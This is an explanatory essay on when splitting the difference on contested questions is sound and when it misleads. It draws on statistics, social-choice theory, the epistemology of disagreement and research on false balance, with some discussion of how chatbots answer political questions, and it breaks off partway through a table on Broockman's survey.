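# When splitting the difference on contested questions is wisdom and when it is failure

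## What a middle answer is, and why it can help or mislead

When people disagree about a public question, whoever has to give one answer on behalf of them all often chooses something between the sides. Juries do this when they set damages, and committees when they set budgets. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too when users ask about immigration, taxes or punishment. But "middle answer" can mean several different things, which are easy to confuse.

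Suppose some people in a country want it to admit 20,000 refugees a year, others want 100,000, and a user asks a chatbot how many it should admit. The chatbot could reply 60,000 because that is halfway. This is an *averaged answer*, a position between the opposing ones that the writer reached by arithmetic, or just by softening the tone, without anyone's consent. A *compromise* is a set of terms that both camps would accept although neither ranks them first. Here it might be 45,000 with extra money for the towns that take refugees in, or even 60,000, but there may be no terms that both camps would accept. In a *balanced account*, the writer sets out the main positions and the reasons for them without picking a number.

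These replies commit the writer to different claims about the people in the dispute. A writer can get 60,000 from the two original figures alone, without knowing whether the low camp worries about housing or wages, or whether anyone in either camp could accept 60,000. A reader may well still take the figure for something that reasonable people have settled on. Someone who offers a compromise predicts that the camps will accept its terms, and is wrong if they refuse. Someone who writes a balanced account claims that people really hold these positions for these reasons, which can also be false.

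Political theorists often argue about whether compromise is good but seldom about what it is. Baume and Papadopoulos (2022), in *Against compromise in democracy*, find that definitions typically involve the parties adjusting to each other to settle a disagreement and consenting to the terms. One definition they cite adds that each party supports a position it considers inferior. By that standard, 60,000 is only a proposal, since nobody has adjusted or agreed to anything.

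A compromise also need not fall on a single scale between two positions. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2013) gives the US Tax Reform Act of 1986 as an example. The act closed loopholes that favoured the wealthy, which suited liberal principles, and cut the top tax rates, which violated them. For conservatives the reverse was true. Each side gave up something it valued and still preferred the result to the existing law. Even so, moderate people may not welcome a moderate proposal. According to the same essay, most Americans approve of compromise in general but tend to reject particular compromises, and they are least open to compromise on the issues they care about most.

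A balanced account also takes judgement, even though it looks like the safe choice. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate AI answers on political questions, uses hand-picked issues and assumes two main sides to each. The paper acknowledges that deciding which sides to include is the harder problem, because an answer that covered every position would be far too long. In the refugee case, some people want no refugees at all and others want no cap, and a writer who leaves both groups out is setting the limits of the debate.

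### Questions with no halfway number

Unlike the refugee question, the question of whether to keep the death penalty is not about numbers. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 Gallup poll, 49% of Americans favoured the death penalty for a person convicted of murder, the first reading below half since 1971. In the same poll of 1,200 adults, 45% were against it (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*).

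The 49% in those figures is a share of people, so it doesn't show that the country, or anyone in it, holds a middle view. A state either executes murderers or it doesn't. It could reserve execution for fewer crimes or suspend executions for some years, but each of these is a separate policy with its own supporters and opponents, and someone who thinks execution is wrong in itself won't regard fewer executions as half of what they wanted. The wording of the question also matters. Another Gallup question, which appears in Gallup's *Death Penalty* (2006), offers a choice between execution and life imprisonment without parole, an alternative that the yes-or-no question leaves out.

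The near-even split isn't secure either. Three months before Gallup's poll came out, the Pew Research Center found a majority in favour of the death penalty (Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). In Pew's survey, 68% considered the death penalty morally justified for murder and 59% said it doesn't deter serious crime. If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% hold both views. Their position is mixed, but it isn't a midpoint between keeping the penalty and abolishing it.

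The same thing happens with language models that have to answer yes or no. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss election questionnaire with four graded answers to each question, then had leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. On the questionnaire, the eight models compared mostly agreed best with left-wing parties. On the referenda, most of them agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right. Having two possible answers instead of four explains some of the size of that shift but, Barmettler argues, not its direction. "Centrist" here describes the parties a model agreed with. Those parties recommended either yes or no each time, so a model that agreed with them wasn't splitting the difference.

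### Mean, median and midpoint

Even where a scale exists, "the middle" can be any of several numbers. If five people place themselves at 0, 0, 1, 10 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, the median is 1, the mean is 4.2 and the midpoint of the scale is 5.

- The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of people: (0 + 0 + 1 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 4.2.
- The *median* is the position of the person in the middle of the line, with as many people on one side as on the other: 1.
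- The *midpoint* is halfway between the two opposing positions: (0 + 10) / 2 = 5.

An answer of "about 4 or 5" would sound moderate, but none of the five people holds a position near it. The closest person, at 1, is more than three points from the mean and four from the midpoint.

The Victorian statistician Francis Galton considered which of these numbers a group should use when it has to fix one sum, such as a jury's award of damages. He chose the median, because a majority of the voters will think any other figure too high or too low. Of the five people above, for example, three want to go lower than 4.2. The mean also gives voting power to cranks "in proportion to their crankiness." Galton published the argument in 1907, and *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (Pearson, 1924) recounts it, with the quotation, in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

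If the five members of a committee want refugee numbers of 20,000, 20,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 100,000, the mean is 54,000. If one of the members at 100,000 asks for 500,000 instead, the mean rises to 134,000 and the midpoint between the extremes rises from 60,000 to 260,000, while the median stays at 30,000. Anyone who knows that the final answer will be a mean or a midpoint has a reason to exaggerate.

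The median isn't a compromise either. Two of the five people on the ten-point scale are nine points away from it, and Galton's argument gives them no reason to accept it. The argument also depends on each person liking an option less the further it is from their favourite (single-peaked preferences), which isn't true for every question.

The mean is sometimes more accurate than the median. In the same year, Galton analysed 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock show. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to the original papers and corrected some errors in the published figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was 1,197, the same as the ox's weight after slaughter and dressing.

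Luck surely played some part in an exact hit in a single contest. Still, averaging can work in such a case because the ox had one true weight, and some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors offset each other. Galton also thought the conditions were unusually good, since the entrants wanted the prize, the sixpenny fee put off jokers, and passion didn't bias the guesses. Few arguments about refugees are like that. Pooling independent estimates may help with the parts of the refugee question that have one true answer, such as how many homes stand empty or what last year's arrivals cost. But the right number of refugees can't be measured the way an ox's weight can.

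Averages can mislead about language models in the same way. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models for Swedish texts on 107 political proposals and scored each text from +2 (wholly for) to −2 (wholly against). They point out that an average near zero can mean neutral texts, or texts for and against that cancel out. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, the model Grok averaged −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. But 12 of its texts were in favour, 37 were against and 25 were neutral, and 31 of the 49 that took a side never mentioned the opposing side. OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok did so on only 9. The exact counts are provisional because another language model did the scoring and human coders hadn't finished checking the scores.

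### The argument to moderation, and Aristotle's mean

The *argument to moderation* is the fallacy of concluding that a position is true, or best, because it lies between two others. If one person dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066 and another to 1166, the midpoint, 1116, is still wrong, because the battle took place in 1066.

A middle position can be correct, and a compromise can be the best option available. The fallacy is to infer that a position is correct because it is in the middle. If a country has room to house about 60,000 refugees a year, 60,000 may be a sensible figure because of the housing, even if it also happens to fall halfway between two proposals. Rejecting 60,000 because it sounds like an evasive compromise would be equally bad reasoning.

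People who defend middle answers sometimes appeal to Aristotle, who held that virtue is a mean between excess and deficiency. Courage, for example, lies between cowardice and rashness. But in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (online as Standard Ebooks' *Moral Virtue*), Aristotle distinguishes this mean from the halfway point. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds is too little, it doesn't follow that the trainer should order six, which would be too little for Milo, a famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The mean that matters for virtue depends on the person and the circumstances, unlike the arithmetical mean, which is the same for everybody.

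Aristotle's mean can be far from the midpoint between two extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that some situations call for great anger, in which case great anger is the mean. Aristotle also thought that some acts, such as murder and theft, have no right amount.

A well-known objection to the doctrine is that many choices don't involve quantities. Someone deciding how much to spend on a wedding present can look for an amount that is neither too large nor too small, but someone deciding whether to go to the wedding or keep another obligation isn't choosing an amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Aristotle's behalf that a juror's choice between guilty and not guilty has no middle, but a good juror is neither too credulous nor too suspicious in reaching the verdict.

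Aristotle's most useful point for anyone answering a contested question seems to be that balance can belong to the way a person weighs the considerations, and a person who weighs them well may still come down entirely on one side. The doctrine of the mean can't settle the refugee dispute, because Aristotle leaves the right amount to the judgement of a person of practical wisdom, and each camp believes it has already shown that judgement.

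### How a language model learns to answer

A chatbot may give a middle answer without any of this reasoning. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the numbers to make the correct one more likely. A model with only this training can continue almost any kind of text, including a speech for either refugee camp.

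Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Many developers now also use comparisons made by other AI systems. The developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. When the people who compare answers disagree about politics, pooling their choices can favour an answer that few of them dislike. This stage doesn't always pull answers towards the centre, and Barmettler considers it the likely cause of the left-of-centre lean that many researchers have measured with questionnaires. In either case, when a chatbot replies "60,000", it hasn't surveyed people to get that number.

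### The order of the checks

Someone writing the refugee answer, or judging a chatbot's, can start by separating facts from values, because evidence can settle factual questions such as how many homes are empty. They can then find out whether the question has a middle position, whether anyone holds it, and what people think after hearing the other side. Only then is it worth trying to build a compromise from what each side needs, and in some disputes people will refuse any such compromise. The writer can then choose between giving a verdict, proposing a compromise and describing the views, while watching for the influence of training on a model's answers. Finally, they can show the answer to people on each side and ask whether they recognise their views in it.

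## Separate the facts from the values, and weigh the facts

Most political questions involve at least one factual question. Whether a higher minimum wage would put low-paid workers out of work, and how many, is a factual question, though a hard one. How much job loss is worth accepting in return for higher pay is a question of value. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain rise would give a million workers an extra $2,000 a year and put 20,000 others out of work. Some people would call that a good bargain. Others would object that some of the poorest workers would lose their jobs so that the rest could earn more. They could keep disagreeing no matter how good the data became.

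One way to split a mixed question is to suppose each side's factual claims are true in turn, and see whether the two sides would still disagree. An opponent of a minimum wage rise who would support it if nobody lost a job is mainly disputing a fact. An opponent who thinks the state has no business setting wages would still object, and employment studies aren't relevant to that objection. Many people object on both grounds, so an answer has to address each separately.

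The wording of a seemingly factual claim can hide a value judgement. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used results from the University of Chicago's regular poll of leading US economists. Of the economists, 86% agreed and 4% disagreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumers' welfare. One who disagreed commented, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." This economist doesn't seem to have expected unusual effects on fares or the supply of taxis, but objected to calling the policy a gain in welfare when some people end up worse off.

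A similar problem affects the poll's statement that low-skilled people would find it "noticeably harder" to get a job if the federal minimum wage went up. Two economists who expect the same small loss of jobs could answer differently because only one of them considers it noticeable. A better question would specify the size of the rise, the group of workers and the period, and require a numerical answer.

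On that statement, 38% of the economists agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain, so "economists are divided" was a fair report when they voted more than ten years ago. The same words would have badly misled people about another statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules on cars' fuel economy. 93% agreed with that one and 2% disagreed. Both questions sound like ordinary political disputes, so a writer has to look up what economists think to find out whether they are divided on each one.

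### Splitting confidence instead of the figure

Philosophers have written a lot about what two people should do when they disagree about a fact and neither seems better placed to judge it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who study the same crime statistics and reach opposite conclusions about whether the death penalty significantly deterred crime in Texas in the 1980s. Each regards the other as an *epistemic peer*, which for Elga means that, before looking into the matter, each would have thought the other equally likely to be right if they disagreed. Elga argues that each friend should give the other's conclusion the same weight as their own, a position called the *equal weight view*.

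The standard example, from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), is a restaurant bill. Five people agree to split a bill equally with a 20% tip. Two of them work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Christensen thinks each should become less confident in their own figure and consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

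Neither of them has any reason to believe the answer is $44, since it is wrong if either calculation is correct. They should split their confidence, perhaps giving 45% to each person's figure and 10% to the possibility that both are wrong, and then check the sum with a calculator.

The halfway figure is sometimes reasonable. Christensen also describes two equally good weather forecasters who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Moving to about 50% makes sense because the figures are already degrees of confidence. If two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, an estimate of 70 also seems fine, since thermometers tend to be out by small amounts in either direction, much like the people who guessed the weight of Galton's ox. But someone who forgets to carry a digit in mental arithmetic can be out by $2 or by $20, and averaging the result with somebody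 else's correct sum doesn't cancel the error. Anyone averaging two estimates therefore needs some idea of the kinds of errors the people who made them tend to make.

Elga's main argument for equal weight is that rejecting it leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose two friends with equally good eyesight judge a long series of horse races, never learn the official results, and often disagree about who won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, that friend could eventually conclude, "I'm clearly the better judge," with no evidence except that the two had often disagreed.

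Not every claim deserves equal confidence. In another version of Christensen's example, the second person says everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The first person can stay almost as confident in $43 as before, because checking that a share is smaller than the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the second person evidently didn't check. Christensen requires the reason for discounting the other person to be independent of the disputed calculation, so the first person can't use their own answer of $43 as proof that the second person is wrong.

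Critics worry that equal weight would make people spineless, since on nearly every controversial question they know intelligent people who disagree with them. Elga replies that political opponents rarely count each other as peers in the relevant sense. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of that, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann sets those other questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth's reliability.

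That may well save Ann from giving up her opinions, but it's less useful to somebody who has to write one answer for both her and Beth. The two people at the restaurant had a track record in arithmetic that anyone could check, and there's no such record for abortion. Equal weight therefore doesn't give the writer a midpoint or any other number to put in the answer.

### Kelly's reply: the evidence still counts

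The best-known objection to equal weight is that it leaves out the evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly considers two people who have studied the same evidence. One has a *credence* (a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1) of 0.8 in a hypothesis, and the other has a credence of 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely, and the person at 0.2 saw this while the other misread it. Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far.

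The problem is worse if both people are careless. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and average their credences to 0.8. If equal weight is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both, although neither had a good reason for a credence that high before they met and neither has offered one since.

Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take other people's disagreement into account. A mathematician might find a correct proof, show it to several colleagues separately, and hear from each that it fails. Kelly thinks the mathematician should become less confident, because people who have reasoned correctly can't be certain that they have. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what someone should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. Kelly gives no general formula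 for how much each counts, but when a great many people have judged independently, their opinions can outweigh everything else.

Elga and Christensen could answer that the person at 0.2 still can't tell from the inside who misread the evidence. This is a good point, and Kelly partly grants it. But as Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, supporters of the equal weight view have peers who reject it, so by their own rule they should be less sure of it.

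How much a writer should rely on other people's opinions depends a lot on whether the writer can examine the evidence. Kelly agrees that an outsider who knows only that one well-informed person gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2 could reasonably settle on 0.5. A language model that can read the employment studies has more information than that, and shouldn't just count opinions. But if its reading differs from that of most economists who work on those studies, it is usually more likely that the model has misread something.

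### Two ways averaging credences goes wrong

Someone who gives two opinions equal weight doesn't have to average them. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) argue in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that treating two opinions equally only means that swapping them doesn't change the result, and averaging is just one rule with that property.

They discuss another of Christensen's cases, in which a doctor has a credence of 0.97 that a certain dose is right for a patient. An equally qualified colleague works it out separately and reaches 0.96. Averaging to 0.965 would make the first doctor slightly less confident after learning that the colleague agrees. But the first doctor should surely become more confident, since both would have to be wrong for the dose to be wrong.

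Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead. The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it's false. For the first doctor they are 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32 to 1, and for the second they are 0.96 / 0.04, or 24 to 1. Multiplied together they come to about 776 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.999. Written with *p* and *q* for the two credences, the rule is:

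combined credence = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

This simple version works if the two doctors started from even odds and then reached their opinions independently. Suppose instead that both began at 4 to 1 in favour of the dose because it's the usual one. Each doctor's final odds include that factor of 4, so multiplying them counts it twice. Dividing the product by 4 corrects this and gives about 194 to 1, or a probability of 0.995.

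Independence matters just as much. If three people have independent credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, multiplying their odds gives a credence of 0.9. But if the two people at 0.6 had already talked and each moved up to 0.69, multiplying the new odds would give 0.95, because each of their original opinions would count twice. Ten columnists who have all read the same study of the minimum wage are in roughly this situation.

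*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), a later paper on the same rule, is more encouraging about its uses. It explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, and shows that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

Averaging also goes wrong when a question has several parts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.2 chance of rain in Lagos tomorrow and a 0.2 chance that the Canadian parliament will pass a certain bill. A second forecaster gives each a 0.8 chance. Both consider the two events independent.

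| | Rain | Bill passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Second forecaster | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Independent events at 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The averaged credences imply that the events are connected, so anyone who held them and then saw rain in Lagos would have to raise the chance of the bill passing from 0.5 to 0.68. Both forecasters would think that was silly. Easwaran and colleagues make the same point with two coin tosses.

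A defender of averaging might say that 0.34 suits an onlooker who thinks one of the forecasters is generally right but doesn't know which, because rain would be a sign that the second forecaster is the right one. That belief is reasonable, but neither forecaster holds it. Another possible fix is to average the separate chances first and then multiply them, which gives 0.25. Easwaran and colleagues reply that the averaging rule doesn't specify when to do this.

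Multiplying sometimes favours a middle answer, and for a good reason. Suppose one economist thinks a certain wage rise has a 1/2 chance of costing many jobs, a 1/3 chance of costing a few and a 1/6 chance of costing none. Another economist, with independent evidence, gives the same three outcomes 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging makes them all equally likely. Multiplying, as Easwaran and colleagues do with the same fractions, gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so "a few jobs" becomes the most likely outcome although neither economist ranked it first. This happens because each economist had evidence against the other's favourite, but neither had evidence against the middle. In the restaurant case, by contrast, both people had already ruled out the middle answer of $44.

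### False balance

*False balance* means presenting two sides of a factual question as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Climate change is the usual example. Boykoff and Boykoff found in 2004 that most climate change articles in leading US newspapers gave the two sides roughly equal attention, but according to Koehler, about 97% of scientific reports and experts support the view that humans are causing warming. Counting articles doesn't show how readers interpret them, which Koehler studied through experiments.

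In the first three experiments, Koehler showed US adults how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review, and asked them to estimate the film's overall score. Some participants also read short extracts from the most positive and most negative reviews, with labels explaining how Koehler had picked them. The extracts made people worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones. In the third experiment, participants who saw no extracts estimated an average score of 88.9 out of 100 for the acclaimed films, and those who read the two opposing extracts estimated 84.0. Both groups' estimates for the mediocre films averaged about 54.

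Koehler then turned to the economists' poll. Each of 393 participants saw one statement and the exact percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made hardly any difference on the two statements that divided the economists, including the one on the minimum wage. For the two on which economists strongly agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide government policy.

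The effects were fairly small. For films, the opposing extracts reduced people's ability to tell good ones from mediocre ones by about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. But the participants saw the exact numbers, which few newspaper readers do. The effect was largest in the experiment that made people pay attention to each extract by rating it, which suggests that vivid quotations in a real article could do more harm. Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed, so the results don't show how far participants changed their own minds.

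Some organisations try to avoid false balance with *weight-of-evidence* statements, which are statements of where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. The Fairness Doctrine once required US broadcasters to air contrasting views, but NPR, the US public radio network, now tells journalists in its ethics handbook to acknowledge when the balance of evidence "weighs heavily on one side."

Some evidence suggests that this helps. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) describes three experiments in which David Rapp and Megan Imundo presented two positions on climate change as equally valid. People who saw both sides tended to underestimate the scientific consensus, and emphasising that consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers. Koehler cites earlier experiments on vaccines and autism in which numbers worked better alongside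 a photograph of scientists who represented the majority. Koehler also cites research suggesting that vague wording, such as calling an expert "one of the few who disagrees", doesn't fully solve the problem.

Koehler's results suggest that even exact percentages don't fully correct the mistake if a matched pair of quotations follows, so it seems better to avoid the pair. An answer on the carbon tax could open with the 93%, explain the main reason for it, and give the objection a sentence. Koehler suggests testing a similar approach, quoting experts in proportion to how common their views are. The participants in these experiments weren't reading chatbots' answers, but a chatbot that quotes one economist for and one against does much the same as Koehler did, and its users may well make the same mistake.

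### When the experts could be wrong

Experts do sometimes agree on something false. For decades most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and a writer who reported that consensus in 1930 would have passed on a mistake. Splitting the difference between fixed continents and moving ones wouldn't have produced the truth either. Better evidence, much of it from the sea floor, eventually changed geologists' minds. The writer would probably have done best to say that most geologists rejected the theory, explain the evidence for it, and acknowledge that it might be right.

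It's harder to know what to do if the experts share a political bias. If most economists lean the same way politically and this affects how they read the evidence, asking more of them won't help much, because errors only offset each other when people make different ones. Easwaran and colleagues show how much depends on assuming independence. If every member of a jury has an independent 80% chance of being right, a unanimous vote of ten is as much evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. People who share their training, data and politics aren't independent, and Kelly accepts that their agreement counts for less.

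So a writer should find out whether experts with different politics agree. The organisers of the Chicago poll chose economists with a range of political affiliations, which makes it harder to dismiss the 93% on the carbon tax as partisan. But all of them came from elite US research universities, so they could still share a blind spot. Economists also have no special authority on whether a wage rise is worth the jobs it would eliminate, though they know more than most people about how many that would be.

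### When the evidence leans only moderately

Many factual questions fall somewhere between the carbon tax and the minimum wage. In the Chicago poll, 40% of economists agreed that automation and information technology are a central reason why US median wages had stagnated, 24% disagreed and 35% were uncertain. "Economists are divided" would hide that supporters clearly outnumbered opponents. "Economists blame automation" would be worse, since most didn't endorse the statement. A writer can say in one sentence that more agreed than disagreed and that about a third weren't sure.

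How much a moderate lean matters depends on what people will do with it. In another of Christensen's examples, two theories could explain a patient's symptoms, and each calls for a different treatment. One doctor gives the first theory 65% and the second 35%, and an equally good colleague gives the reverse. The treatment for the first theory is excruciating. If that theory really is 65% likely, the pain is probably worth it for a better chance of saving the patient's life. If the doctors decide that the theories are equally likely, and each treatment works about as well when its theory is true, the painful one no longer has an advantage. They should then choose the other treatment rather than give half of each, which might well be useless.

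Someone answering a question about the minimum wage can separate facts from values in the same way. They can give the range of job losses that good studies find for a rise of that size, say which part of the range looks most likely and how sure anyone can be, and then explain how the choice depends on values. People who worry most about job losses have a reason to want a smaller or slower rise, while those who worry most about low pay have a reason to accept a greater risk of job losses. Readers can then disagree with the estimate without rejecting the account of their values.

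## Find out whether the question has a middle and whether anyone holds it

Once the facts have been dealt with, what remains is usually a choice between policies, which may not have a middle. Galton's argument for the median depends on there being one, because it works only for *single-peaked* preferences. Someone's preferences are single-peaked if a graph of how much they like each option along a line rises to one peak, at their favourite, and then falls.

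*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. (Wind has become much cheaper since then, but the logic is the same.) People who care most about the environment rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and people who care most about cost do the reverse. Those who like gas best may put either of the others second. All of these rankings fit a line from coal through gas to wind, and only rankings that put gas last do not.

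The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median person's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same line, meaning that each person likes options less the further they lie on either side of their favourite. Suppose the line runs from coal through gas to wind, and out of 101 people, 40 want coal, 26 want gas and 35 want wind. The 51st person along the line wants gas. Gas has the fewest first choices, but it beats coal by 61 votes to 40, because the wind supporters prefer it to coal, and it beats wind by 66 to 35, because the coal supporters prefer it to wind.

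The reason is the one Galton gave for sums of money: a majority will think that any other option lies too far in one direction. (With an even number of voters there can be a tie.)

So a middle option can have a good claim to represent the group even if few people rank it first. List and colleagues call it an attractive "compromise", and the quotation marks fit because the 75 people who wanted coal or wind haven't agreed to it.

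### When people like the middle option least

Now suppose a country is fighting a war abroad. It can fight with everything it has, keep up a limited war, or leave. Measured by the amount of force, the limited war is in the middle. But some people want the government either to win or to get out. They would rather leave than have soldiers die in a war that the government isn't trying to win, so they like the limited war least. Suppose they make up a third of the public, and two other groups make up a third each:

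| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or get out | Fight fully | Leave | Limited war |
| Doves | Leave | Limited war | Fight fully |
| Cautious hawks | Limited war | Fight fully | Leave |

Two thirds of the public prefer fighting fully to leaving, two thirds prefer leaving to a limited war, and two thirds prefer a limited war to fighting fully. Each person has a sensible ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so the public as a whole has no ranking. This is *Condorcet's paradox*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it.

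Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore choose the result. If the public votes first between fighting fully and leaving, fighting fully wins but then loses to the limited war. If it votes first between leaving and the limited war, leaving wins but then loses to fighting fully. A writer who accurately reports only one of these comparisons can make any of the three policies look like the majority's choice.

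Rearranging the three options on the line doesn't help, because an order works only if nobody ranks the middle option last, and here each option is somebody's last choice.

A line can also exist and be useless. Suppose everyone is in the all-or-nothing camp. Half the public ranks fighting fully first and leaving second, the other half reverses those two, and everybody puts the limited war last. These rankings fit a line with the limited war at one end, fighting fully in the middle and leaving at the other. But the line doesn't stand for anything. List and colleagues distinguish a merely geometric order like this from one along a real issue, such as cost against cleanliness. A writer who looked only at the amount of force would recommend the limited war as the moderate option, even though everybody considers it the worst.

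### How close people come to sharing a line

In a large population, a few people will always have unusual rankings. List and colleagues therefore use a measure called *proximity to single-peakedness*, which is the largest share of people whose rankings all fit one common line. If *n* people rank the options and the largest group that fits a single line has *m* members, then

*S* = *m* / *n*

Suppose 100 people rank the three energy sources. 30 rank coal first and gas second, 25 rank gas first, 30 rank wind first and gas second, and 15 rank wind first, coal second and gas last, perhaps because they think new gas plants would delay the switch to wind. The other 85 all fit the line from coal through gas to wind, and no other line fits more people, so *S* is 0.85. Gas still beats both coal and wind, each by 55 votes to 45.

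If ten more of the wind supporters decided that gas was worse than coal, *S* would drop to 0.75, and coal would beat gas by 55 to 45. Gas would still beat wind by the same margin. If 13 of the 25 gas supporters put wind second, wind would beat coal by 58 to 42, and there would be another circle. Coal, gas and wind would still have as many first choices as before, so most polls wouldn't show the difference, because they ask people only for their favourite.

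The lowest possible score depends on the number of options. With three options and no ties, at least two thirds of people always fit some line, so the war example's score of 0.67 is the worst possible. The minimum is 1/3 for four options and 2/15 for five. List and colleagues found that, in a million sets of random rankings of three options, one option was more likely to beat all the others when the score was higher.

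People who disagree about the answer to a question can still come to share a line by agreeing on what the question is about, for example cost against pollution. List and colleagues call this *meta-agreement* and offer it as one explanation for their finding that people's rankings tend to move closer to a single line after discussion. But people may also copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings fit a line, the public's will too, even if few people could explain what the line measures.

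### Majorities that contradict each other

When a question has several parts, a writer who combines the most popular view on each part can end up with a contradiction, even if everyone's own views are consistent.

The standard example is a court of three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

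| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the judges thinks there was a valid contract, a majority thinks the defendant broke it, and a majority thinks the defendant isn't liable. No judge believes all three, and nobody could without rejecting the legal rule. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

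The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No rule for combining judgments can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers on connected propositions like these if it accepts any consistent set of views from each person, counts everyone equally and treats every proposition in the same way. The court therefore has to give up at least one of these properties. It can defensibly vote on the two premises and deduce that the defendant is liable, or vote on liability directly and find that the defendant isn't.

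Budgets work much the same way. One voter wants to cut taxes, cut spending and balance the books. Another wants to raise taxes, raise spending and balance the books. A third wants lower taxes and higher spending and is willing to borrow. Two of the three want lower taxes, two want higher spending and two want a balanced budget. A chatbot could accurately report each majority, but if it recommended all three positions together as the moderate programme most people want, it would be recommending something impossible. So before combining popular positions, a writer should check that a real person could hold them all at once.

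### People who look moderate on average

Even when a question has a middle position, very few people may hold it. Surveys often seem to show that most Americans are moderates, but many of these surveys combine each person's answers to many questions into one score on a scale from liberal to conservative. Someone with strong left-wing views on half the issues and strong right-wing views on the other half ends up in the centre.

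Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, compares an imaginary voter and legislator. The voter wants to open the borders and bar gay people from teaching in public schools. The legislator would allow same-sex civil unions but not marriage, and would limit low-skilled immigration. If a survey asks only whether gay marriage should be illegal and whether the government should restrict immigration, the voter gives one conservative answer and one liberal one, and scores as a moderate. The legislator gives two conservative answers and scores as an extremist, despite favoring milder policies than the voter.

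To find out how common such voters are, Broockman surveyed Americans on 12 issues, including health care, guns, immigration, taxes and abortion. Each question offered seven concrete policies, ordered from left to right. Point 3 was the typical position of Democratic politicians, point 5 was that of Republican politicians, and point 4 was a moderate policy between them, often the existing law. Points 1 and 2 were further left than almost any Democrat in Congress would go, and points 6 and 7 were further right than most leading Republicans would go. Research assistants had catalogued the positions of all 100 senators to set the scales.

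When Broockman averaged each person's answers, most people scored near 4. But on the typical issue, only 18% chose the moderate policy, and about 45% chose one more extreme than either party's. People with moderate scores on a standard ideological scale were no more likely to support moderate policies than people with extreme scores.

The typical issue hides a lot of variation, though. These are the figures for four of the twelve:

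| Issue | Chose the moderate policy | Went beyond either party | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
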